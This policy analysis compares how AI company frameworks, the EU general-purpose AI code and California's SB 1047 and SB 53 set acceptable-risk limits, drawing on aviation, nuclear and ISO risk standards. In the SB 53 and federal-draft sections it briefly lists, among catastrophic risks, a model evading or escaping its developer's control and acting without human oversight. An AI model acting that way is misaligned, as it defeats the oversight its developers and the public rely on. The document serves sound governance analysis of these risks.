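Meta did best on risk tolerance mainly because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Some companies gave numbers for severity but not for the highest probability they would accept. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind called its thresholds on misaligned models exploratory and expressly declined to set risk acceptance criteria for them.

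All 12 companies scored 0% on a criterion from Campos and colleagues' proposal for justifying departures from other industries' risk norms. None of their frameworks explains why its risk tolerance differs from those in industries such as aviation or nuclear power. The scores don't show how large the differences are, because no company stated a complete tolerance to compare. Only Google DeepMind scored above 0% for seeking outside guidance on its tolerance, with 10%.

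This criterion contributes very little to the overall scores. It makes up half of a category worth 20% of the tolerance score, which in turn is worth 35% of one of the four areas:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.00875.

A company with a perfect justification would therefore gain less than one percentage point overall.

The assessment has other limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company could score well while ignoring its own promises, or badly despite good private practices. The version of Anthropic's policy they scored dates from May 2025 and was rewritten in February 2026. Three of the assessment's authors also helped write the Campos proposal, which supplied the criteria. Their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that connection and publish their reasons for every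 score, so readers can check each one.

The detailed scores also suggest which practices from other industries AI companies can most easily adopt. A company that matched the best existing practice on every organisational criterion, such as board oversight and auditing, would score 75% in that area, but doing the same for risk tolerance would earn only 23%. Stelling and colleagues think this may be because companies can take organisational practices from banking, nuclear power and aviation, while methods for defining and measuring AI risk may not exist yet. The low tolerance scores don't prove this explanation, however, since a company could state how much risk it accepts before it can measure that risk accurately.

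## Industrial risk management in the drafting of the EU general-purpose AI code

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to a procedure used in industrial risk management. They must identify the risks of their most capable models, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. The drafters took this procedure, and some of its wording, from general standards on managing risk. Each company still decides how much risk is too much, because the drafters did not adopt a limit from any industry.

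### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act gives four duties to providers (the companies that put models on the market) whose models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

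Article 55 doesn't state how much risk may remain after mitigation, so the code's drafters had to add the idea of acceptable risk. Article 9 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, already required providers to judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable and whether the overall remaining risk is too. The final code contains the same two tests, as does ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices. The code cites only Article 55 as the legal basis for the commitment that includes these tests, so the link to Article 9 and ISO 14971 is only a resemblance.

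The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. In a statement on the *AI Act Documents* website, the chairs say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

### The ISO 31000 cycle

ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. A port that stores fuel might use it to manage the risk of fire. The port first sets criteria, such as the highest yearly chance of a major fire it will accept. It identifies the ways a fire could start, then analyses how likely each is and how much damage it would do. It evaluates the risk by comparing the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the port treats it, perhaps by installing foam sprinklers, and estimates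 it again.

The final code has a counterpart for each stage:

| Stage in ISO 31000 | Counterpart in the final code |
|---|---|
| Set criteria | Describe and justify acceptance criteria in a written framework (Measures 1.1 and 4.1) |
| Identify risks | List systemic risks and write scenarios for them (Commitment 2) |
| Analyse risks | Test the model, model the paths to harm and estimate the risk (Commitment 3) |
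| Evaluate risks | Decide whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4) |
| Treat risks | Add safety and security measures, then assess again (Commitments 5 and 6) |

The drafters followed the wording of ISO 31000 as well as its stages. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) calls for companies to assess risk "systematically, iteratively, and collaboratively", using the best available information "supplemented by further enquiry as necessary". It also allows qualitative or quantitative analysis "depending on the circumstances and intended use". All three phrases are in the standard's 2018 edition. In an explanatory note, the chairs wrote that their primary goal was to make these measures "align closely with existing standards in risk management". They did not name the standards, but such close matches are hard to explain unless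 ISO 31000 was one of them.

Some of the wording remains in the final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its glossary defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation" with regard to systemic risk. The corresponding phrase in ISO 31000 is "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization".

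The choice of standard may also help explain why companies set their own limits. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should decide how much risk to take in light of its own objectives. This is sensible when a company is mainly risking its own money, but less so when outsiders bear the risk.

Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of the code's risk assessment group, and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. For frontier AI, they prioritize ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns harm to people and ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. The code's definition of risk is closer to Guide 51's, because it follows the AI Act in defining risk by the probability and severity of harm. But the code is much closer to ISO 31000 on who decides how much risk is acceptable.

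### From "intolerable" tiers to acceptance criteria

The line between acceptable and unacceptable risk changed in every version:

| Version | How a company draws the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Tiers of severity", at least one of them "intolerable" without safeguards | The company stops, unless better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis justify continuing |
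| Second draft, December 2024 | "Risk tiers", with an "unacceptable" tier for each risk | The company justifies why its safeguards should make the risk acceptable |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "Systemic risk acceptance criteria", set in advance | The comparison with the criteria informs the decision to proceed |
| Final text, July 2025 | Acceptance criteria, normally measurable tiers based on capabilities, plus a safety margin | The company proceeds only if the risks are acceptable |

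In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the chairs proposed that companies sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers. One tier had to mark the point at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which is close to the Seoul wording. The chairs asked readers whether a standard for such tiers was already forming, and whether "severity" might cause confusion, since risk combines severity with probability. A month later, they used the term "risk tiers" and replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable".

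The code's first draft was closer to the British ALARP duty than the final text is. It required companies to use safeguards to keep risks "below an intolerable level" and to describe "how risk will be minimised beyond that". ALARP similarly requires British employers whose risks are already below the upper limit to keep reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) still required companies to reach acceptable risk levels and to "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate".

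The final commitments on safeguards require only that the risks be acceptable. A company that meets its own criteria has no clear duty to add another safeguard, even a very cheap one. A recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) partly makes up for this by stating that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. On that point the code sets a higher standard than British regulators, who usually accept established good practice.

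The final text is also stricter than the first draft, of November 2024, about using benefits to justify risks. Under the first draft, a company could have used a cost-benefit analysis to justify continuing with a model that failed the company's own conditions. Under Measure 4.2 of the final text, it may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". A company might still get much the same result by including expected benefits in its criteria, but it would have to justify those criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

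Under the second draft, the AI Office could have recommended one risk limit for the whole industry. Tiers were to be on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and companies would have followed any guidance from the AI Office, "including but not limited to the choice of unacceptable level of risk". Measure 4.1 of the final text has no common scale and doesn't mention guidance on the level of risk. Under a recital, however, signatories are to interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, so a much less direct route to a common limit may remain.

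In December 2024 the chairs also proposed letting companies define tiers by expected harm alone, which would have allowed risk thresholds like those used in other industries. The final text requires tiers to be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and lets companies add risk estimates. This matches the advice that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had published earlier in 2024. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the code's governance group, so their review of aviation, nuclear and shipping limits may have influenced the code, if so as an argument against using such limits directly. But most AI companies already used capability thresholds, so the drafters didn't need the review to arrive at them.

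### The dropped performance indicators

The second draft contained dozens of numerical targets, which the chairs called key performance indicators. At least 80% of the tests for the highest risk tier were to be state of the art. Large companies were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. They were also to spend 75% as much engineering time on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities as on their largest project outside safety.

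These targets measured effort and thoroughness, and none of the risk assessment targets capped the probability of harm or the number of deaths. One set a goal of 100% for the share of risks with an unacceptable tier, which a company could have met by setting every tier far too high.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the target for engineering hours. It argued that a fixed percentage would lock in current methods when companies should be developing better techniques and automated tools. In March 2025 the chairs removed all the indicators and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final code. They had received 336 responses to the second draft, so it is impossible to tell how much this paper contributed to the decision.

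### Applying Measure 4.1 to one model

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, based its sample framework for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, on the third draft of the code. The framework's unacceptable tier covers models that give "expert-level, interactive guidance" and so significantly raise non-experts' chances of making a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. This threshold specifies a severity but not a probability. METR also warns that scores on public tests don't translate clearly into real-world harm.

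The final code requires tiers to be measurable, so the company has to choose a measurement anyway. In this invented example, it uses a test of laboratory planning:

| Tier | Test score | Safeguards the company considers sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 40% | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | 40% to 59% | The same, plus a filter on answers and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | 60% or more | The same, plus identity checks for anyone who asks about advanced biology |

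The model scores 52%, which is in tier 2. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for flaws in the tests, later improvements in the model and failures of the safeguards. The company's past tests have understated a model's ability by up to 6 percentage points, and it expects new software tools to add 5 points after release. The score it should plan for is

52 + 6 + 5 = 63%.

The company therefore has to treat the model as tier 3 and introduce identity checks, or else not release it. Without the margin, it would have released the model with weaker safeguards.

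The model stays in tier 3 even with identity checks, because they don't lower its score. The company has to explain why tier 3 is acceptable with these safeguards, allowing for the chance that someone gets round them. It also has to estimate the probability and severity of harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the next step as comparing these estimates with the predefined tiers. But a tier may mention only capabilities, so the company has to show how those capabilities relate to harm. Industrial engineers would do this with a calculation that runs from the failure of a component to a death. The code requires risk modelling but leaves the method to the company.

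The company then repeats the exercise for other risks, such as cyberattacks, and judges whether the overall risk is acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, details the safety margin and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. One such condition might be a tool that raises the model's score by more than 5 points.

Measure 4.1 also requires the company's tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. Since the company treats the model as tier 3, it should define a tier 4, and its framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds tier 3. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped from its own policy a similar promise to define levels in advance.

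A competitor could set the boundary of tier 3 at 80% and release the same model without identity checks. Both companies would have measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification. To stop this, the AI Office would have to show, without a common scale, that the competitor's justification was inadequate.

### The standards and industries that people cited

For computer security, the drafters cited several standards in the second draft, including ISO/IEC 27001, NIST 800-53 (a US government catalogue of security controls) and SOC 2 (an auditing scheme). They also set a benchmark from RAND, an American research organisation that has graded ways of protecting model weights. The industry paper on the second draft called for the code to rely more on technical standards and less on detailed instructions, and listed eight standards or families of standards.

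The final text partly meets this request. A company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must report how far its security follows international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's.

The security provisions also use numbers to describe the attackers that companies must protect their models against. These include groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Nuclear regulators likewise describe the attackers that a plant's defences must stop, but the code's description closely follows RAND's. So the drafters were willing to adopt an outside body's figures where a detailed proposal for AI already existed.

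The code's drafters had no such proposal to adopt on acceptable risk. None of the drafts' commitments on the subject mentions nuclear power, aviation or process safety, or uses a limit from those industries.

The code's treatment of near misses resembles industrial practice without citing it. The first draft would have required companies to report "near-misses", meaning events that could have become serious incidents but did not. Aviation and process safety have long relied on such reports because disasters are too rare to learn from. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the German lobby register, proposed limiting reporting to confirmed incidents, arguing that near misses were an unclear category that went beyond the Act. Under the final text, a near miss can still oblige a company to reassess its framework, and companies must consider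 near misses when they identify risks.

The final code also reduces some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This resembles GAMAB, the European transport rule that compares a new system with existing ones, but the idea developed within the drafts. In December 2024 the chairs encouraged companies to test a model less deeply if most AI safety researchers would expect it to have nearly the same risks as an earlier one. This seems a practical way to avoid repeating expensive tests, so the chairs could easily have thought of it without the transport rule.

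### Requests for a regulator's limit and objections from companies

In a 2025 article on the code, Henry Papadatos cited the American aviation limit as an example for future regulation but did not propose a figure for the code itself. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared AI models to car engines in a response to the third draft. Marcus argued that regulators set safety standards for engines "rather than individually certifying each vehicle model", and that the code could similarly cover the models behind thousands of applications.

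Marcus's comparison is about which product to regulate, not how safe that product has to be. It is also inaccurate for Europe, where manufacturers need approval for each type of car and for many of its parts. The drafts already applied to models when Marcus made the comparison, so it supported the existing approach without changing it.

The two industry papers mostly asked for fewer instructions about how to manage risk. They didn't object to risk tiers or to estimating risk. The paper on the third draft asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional, arguing that the science was immature and few qualified assessors existed. It also asked them to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every company must assess, arguing that manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model and is hard to measure in the model alone.

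Manipulation stayed on the list, which makes the objection more important. Measure 4.1 lets companies use criteria other than tiers only for risks not on the list, so every signatory needs a measurable capability tier for manipulation, even if nobody has a good way to measure it.

Some outside readers wanted the text to be more definite. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section of the third draft and asked who would decide what the word meant. The final text's glossary defines appropriate measures as those that are "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition helps somewhat in choosing a test or a safeguard, but it can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because reducing risk has no obvious stopping point.

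Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, welcomed the third draft's acceptance criteria in its comments, *EU AI Act*, because the criteria make release decisions more transparent. A company can provide this transparency without a limit shared by all companies, since it only has to explain its own decision. LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft more generally as a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results.

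### Why the code has no number

The AI Act partly explains this. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk but doesn't set an acceptable level, and the code is only one way to comply. Independent experts were also poorly placed to decide how many deaths Europeans should accept in exchange for better AI. HSE left the equivalent decision about nuclear power to Parliament and the public.

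The chairs' explanations are mostly about how quickly the technology changes. In December 2024 they wrote that a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive", and that they preferred to require safeguards in proportion to the risk. This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular filter, but a weaker reason not to set a limit on risk, because a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster doesn't depend on which safeguards a company uses.

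The lack of reliable estimates is a better reason not to set a numerical limit. Under the final Measure 3.4, a company may express a risk in words, such as "moderate", or in a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. It may also use figures, but the code's example, "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage", leaves the numbers blank. If a regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, nobody could tell whether a risk described only as "moderate" complied.

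Because the code is voluntary, a company that considers a limit too strict can decline to sign and try to show compliance in some other way. This bargaining power may have discouraged the drafters from proposing a numerical limit, although the published drafts don't mention it.

These reasons justify waiting for better evidence before setting a single legal limit, but they are less convincing for abandoning the common scale of December 2024. Shared capability tiers would not have required probability estimates, and they would have made it much harder for one company to choose a looser boundary than its rivals.

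### What the precautionary principle adds

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a possible harm before the science is settled. It comes from environmental policy, and the code's second draft cites the EU treaty article that contains it. This makes it a documented precedent from outside AI, though one from European law rather than a particular industry. The final recital omits the treaty reference but keeps the principle, "particularly for systemic risks" that companies can't yet fully assess because they lack good data.

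The recital's only specific conclusion is that companies should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. For example, if a million people use an AI agent and the number doubles every six months, 16 million will be using it after two years. The company should consider what could go wrong at that scale, even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

This conclusion affects which risks a company has to examine, but it doesn't require the company to treat an uncertain risk as unacceptable or help it choose a limit. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 affects the final decision more, as in the biology example, where it moved the model up a tier. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, lists uncertainty, future improvements in capabilities and the limits of risk assessment among the things the margin has to cover. An AI company would have to base its margin on how far its earlier tests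 were wrong, and it has only a short record of such tests.

### Signatories and enforcement

Companies that sign the code give the AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, including their acceptance criteria, within five business days of approving them. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore compare companies' risk tiers in detail, but outsiders may not be able to.

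Stelling and colleagues found that companies' published frameworks mostly describe dangerous capabilities without setting a complete risk tolerance. Some would also fit the code poorly. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for its exploratory thresholds on misaligned models, whereas the code requires measurable tiers for loss of control. In 2025, Anthropic's level 3 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, but the code's definition of insider threats includes senior researchers and industrial spies who have joined the company. A signatory could resolve such conflicts in the documents it sends to the AI Office.

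METR (2025) revised its sample framework in August 2025 to follow the final code. The new version has separate sections on deciding whether risks are acceptable, on similarly safe models, and on when the company expects to reach higher tiers.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover companies that haven't signed the code, because the duties come from the Act.

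The AI Office's powers make the code's open wording matter more. A company that releases a model without any acceptance criteria has clearly broken its commitments. If its criteria are lax, the AI Office has to argue that they don't keep the risk acceptable, and the company can reply that no official document defines acceptable risk. American aviation officials can cite published guidance when a calculated failure rate is far above it.

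### European standards that could replace the code

In their drafts, the chairs described the code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Such a standard would have more legal force than the code, because under the Act regulators presume that a provider following it meets the obligations it covers. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes the same effect to the code, but Samwald and colleagues state that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

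In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for a standard on risk management for high-risk AI systems under Article 9, not for general-purpose models. A standard for general-purpose models could start from the same methods. A recital in the final code already allows signatories to rely on international standards where these overlap with the code.

A harmonised standard might not set a limit on risk. ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level, much as the code does for AI companies. For riskier devices, however, an independent body approved by the government must review the manufacturer's risk management before the device can be sold in Europe. If an AI standard copied the ISO text without that review, companies would still be the first to judge their own limits, and the AI Office would have to challenge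 them one at a time.

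## Precedents in the debates on California's frontier-model bills

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Both define the disasters they aim to prevent partly by deaths or damage. Neither sets a numerical limit on the probability of such a disaster or adopts a risk tolerance from another industry. People debating these bills and a later federal draft compared AI with motors, cigarettes, reactors and workplaces, mostly to argue about who should regulate AI and what companies should disclose.

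### Critical harm and reasonable care in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have been the first American law to require companies that build large models to test them for safety, according to Fortune (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines four kinds of "critical harm":

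- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, recklessly or with gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

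The bill doesn't define "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. The bill also excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple test of marginal risk.

Developers had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, they had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, they couldn't release the model. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, a developer could face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training,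 or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of American negligence law, so SB 1047's main precedent was a legal duty that applies to every industry. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand explained the duty as a comparison. A precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. For example, a safeguard might cost $3 million and cut the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. The expected saving is

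0.01 × $500 million = $5 million,

so a developer that left the safeguard out would probably be careless. Under ALARP, the British duty, a developer might also have to buy a safeguard that cost several times the saving. SB 1047 doesn't mention Hand's formula, and courts don't always use it. But a court that did use it would need an estimate of probability, even though the bill sets no limit on one.

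The bill lists four considerations for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. One is whether its safety protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. This resembles British regulators' use of established good practice, but the bill makes the comparison "relevant but not conclusive". The qualification is sensible because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of their competitors didn't provide them either.

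### The margin for safety in earlier versions

An early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, used an idea from engineering, the safety margin. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, "when accounting for a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications. The bill didn't say how large the margin should be.

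Legislators weakened this test in stages. An April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), let developers make the determination but no longer required them to. A later version called the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made the standard "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous. The final bill replaced the test with reasonable care, and its duties don't mention a margin.

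Suppose a company expects its next model to guide a beginner through all but the last step of making a nerve agent. Under the early version of the bill, the company probably couldn't make the determination, because the model would come close to a hazardous capability. Under the final version, the company could argue that its filters and account checks made the remaining risk reasonable. The bill thus moved from a capability threshold with a margin to something closer to a risk threshold, though it used the word "unreasonable" where an industrial regulator might set a number.

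### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information and has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

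The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as SB 53 is formally called, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

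- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the causes as if any one were enough, but the law requires the harm and at least one of the causes.

California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a framework that gives their capability thresholds and explains how they take account of national and international standards, so a company could cite an industrial standard there. The law doesn't tell companies where to set a threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

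The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the size of a disaster. In this invented example, three models could each carry out a cyberattack that kills people but causes no serious injuries and little damage to property:

| Model | Deaths in one attack | Chance of an attack per year | Expected deaths per year | Large enough for SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 in 100 | 0.6 | Yes |
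| B | 60 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000006 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 1 in 2 | 20 | No |

An attack is 100,000 times as likely with model A as with model B, but the 50-person figure doesn't distinguish between them. Only the words "foreseeable and material" could, and the law doesn't specify what probability is material. Model C has by far the most expected deaths but falls outside the definition because the law doesn't add separate incidents together. The British 50-death criterion for industrial sites would distinguish A from B, since A's risk is 50 times the limit of one accident in 5,000 years and B's is far below it.

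This vagueness is less of a problem for a disclosure law than for a ban, because a company that is unsure whether a risk is material can describe it anyway. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's RAISE Act requires harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Few people would call a harm with a 1 in 100 chance probable, though the risk might well be material.

The death threshold in SB 53 changed while legislators were working on the bill. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis puts it at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage. This change makes it less likely that the final figure of 50 came from the British criterion, which also starts at 50 deaths. Legislators probably settled on 50 by bargaining.

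### Motors and sandwich shops

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made one of the best-known comparisons against SB 1047 when he likened AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Ng argued that it therefore makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. In the same way, he thought the law should govern uses of AI and leave the general-purpose model alone. Newsom made a related point in his veto message, criticising the bill for singling out large, expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

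This argument is strong for ordinary products. A hospital or medical regulator can test a diagnostic tool where doctors will use it, while the developer of the underlying model may know little about that setting. The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't submit the project to a regulator, so the developer may be the only one able to test for the danger and add safeguards beforehand. A bomb maker can also easily buy a similar motor from another supplier, whereas a model might supply rare expertise.

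SB 1047 partly addressed the objection by excluding harm that the model had not materially contributed to. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. In the debate on the EU code, Gaia Marcus used car engines to argue that regulators should set standards for models. Whether it makes sense to regulate a component depends on how much of the danger comes from that component.

In an August 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. The comparison supported having some rules but did not address how strict they should be. Opponents could reply that negligence and criminal law already applied to AI, although courts usually act only after harm has occurred.

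The California State Assembly's analysis for the committee that considered SB 1047 in June 2024 opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies about risks ranging from inequality to human extinction. The warning shows that insiders took the danger seriously, but it doesn't specify a limit either. None of these comparisons included a tolerated probability from another industry.

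### The case studies in the governor's report

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on governing AI. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill and bases much of its case on the history of three other industries.

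The first case is the internet. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Experts had already warned about the weaknesses it exploited, but these became harder to fix as more people and companies depended on the network. The paper uses this case to argue for building in safety early.

Cigarette makers had research confirming that smoking was harmful but paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet, and weak federal rules overrode stronger efforts by the states. Bommasani and colleagues see this as a reason to make companies disclose what they know.

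The energy case is similar. Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the companies emphasised uncertainty in public. The report concludes that outsiders should check companies' claims, but adds that AI companies don't necessarily have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

These cases are good evidence for disclosure and independent checks, because in two of them the public lacked information that companies already had. They are much less useful for setting a limit on risk, since a government that knows how many people cigarettes kill must still decide how many deaths to accept. The researchers also deliberately chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so the cases can't show how often early rules turn out to be unnecessary.

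The report balances these failures with three short success stories. Pesticide regulators test for toxicity but can make exceptions in emergencies. California's building code limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, which hasn't stopped builders from putting up houses. American regulators required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern version, and the belts didn't make cars less useful.

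The building code is probably the most instructive of these for AI, because inspectors can check a stair by measuring it. But the code developed through what the report calls "significant trial and error", which is a poor method for hazards that might kill thousands of people the first time. The report also acknowledges that a seat belt protects the person who wears it, whereas individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

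The report cites aviation as a model for reporting accidents. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, which protects people who report problems. The group recommends a similar system for AI, starting with a short list of harms so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. It also warns that even mandatory systems can miss many incidents, such as adverse reactions to vaccines.

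The report uses biosecurity to argue for oversight of models that companies use only internally, since laboratories have to follow safety rules whether or not they release anything. SB 53 covers internal use, but the idea may not have come from the report, because SB 1047 had already referred in 2024 to a developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model.

### Its advice on thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues mostly use "threshold" to mean a rule about which companies or models a law covers. They describe four kinds and illustrate each with an existing law:

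| What the threshold measures | Existing example | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | US firms with at most 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | Exempting small companies |
| The cost of development | US chemical plants that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Training computation |
| The model | US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Score on a test of hacking skills |
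| The impact | Online platforms with 45 million monthly EU users face extra scrutiny | Number of users |

Three of the existing rules determine who faces extra duties. The lead limit restricts the hazard itself, but it caps the amount of lead in a product and doesn't state a probability of harm. Like the limits on pesticide residues in food, it is based on good evidence linking a measured dose to illness. AI researchers have little such evidence linking test scores to harm.

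The report mainly advises legislatures to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue, and one worried about cyberattacks could use test results. Legislatures also have to consider when each number becomes available. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but learns test results only after training and the number of users only after release, so a duty that applies before training can't depend on how many people use the model.

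### How much of the report reached SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also called the bill an attempt to codify those recommendations. In a statement published by the California Legislature, the bill's author credited the report for a provision letting the Attorney General adjust which companies the bill covered.

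SB 53 includes the public disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protections that the report favoured. The casualty and damage figures don't come from the report, which proposes none. Legislators left out some of the report's recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. This omission is significant because the tobacco and oil cases show that companies can mislead people about their own research.

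### The same figures in a federal draft

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and give the government power to block dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covered four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill, based on the proposal, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

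*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

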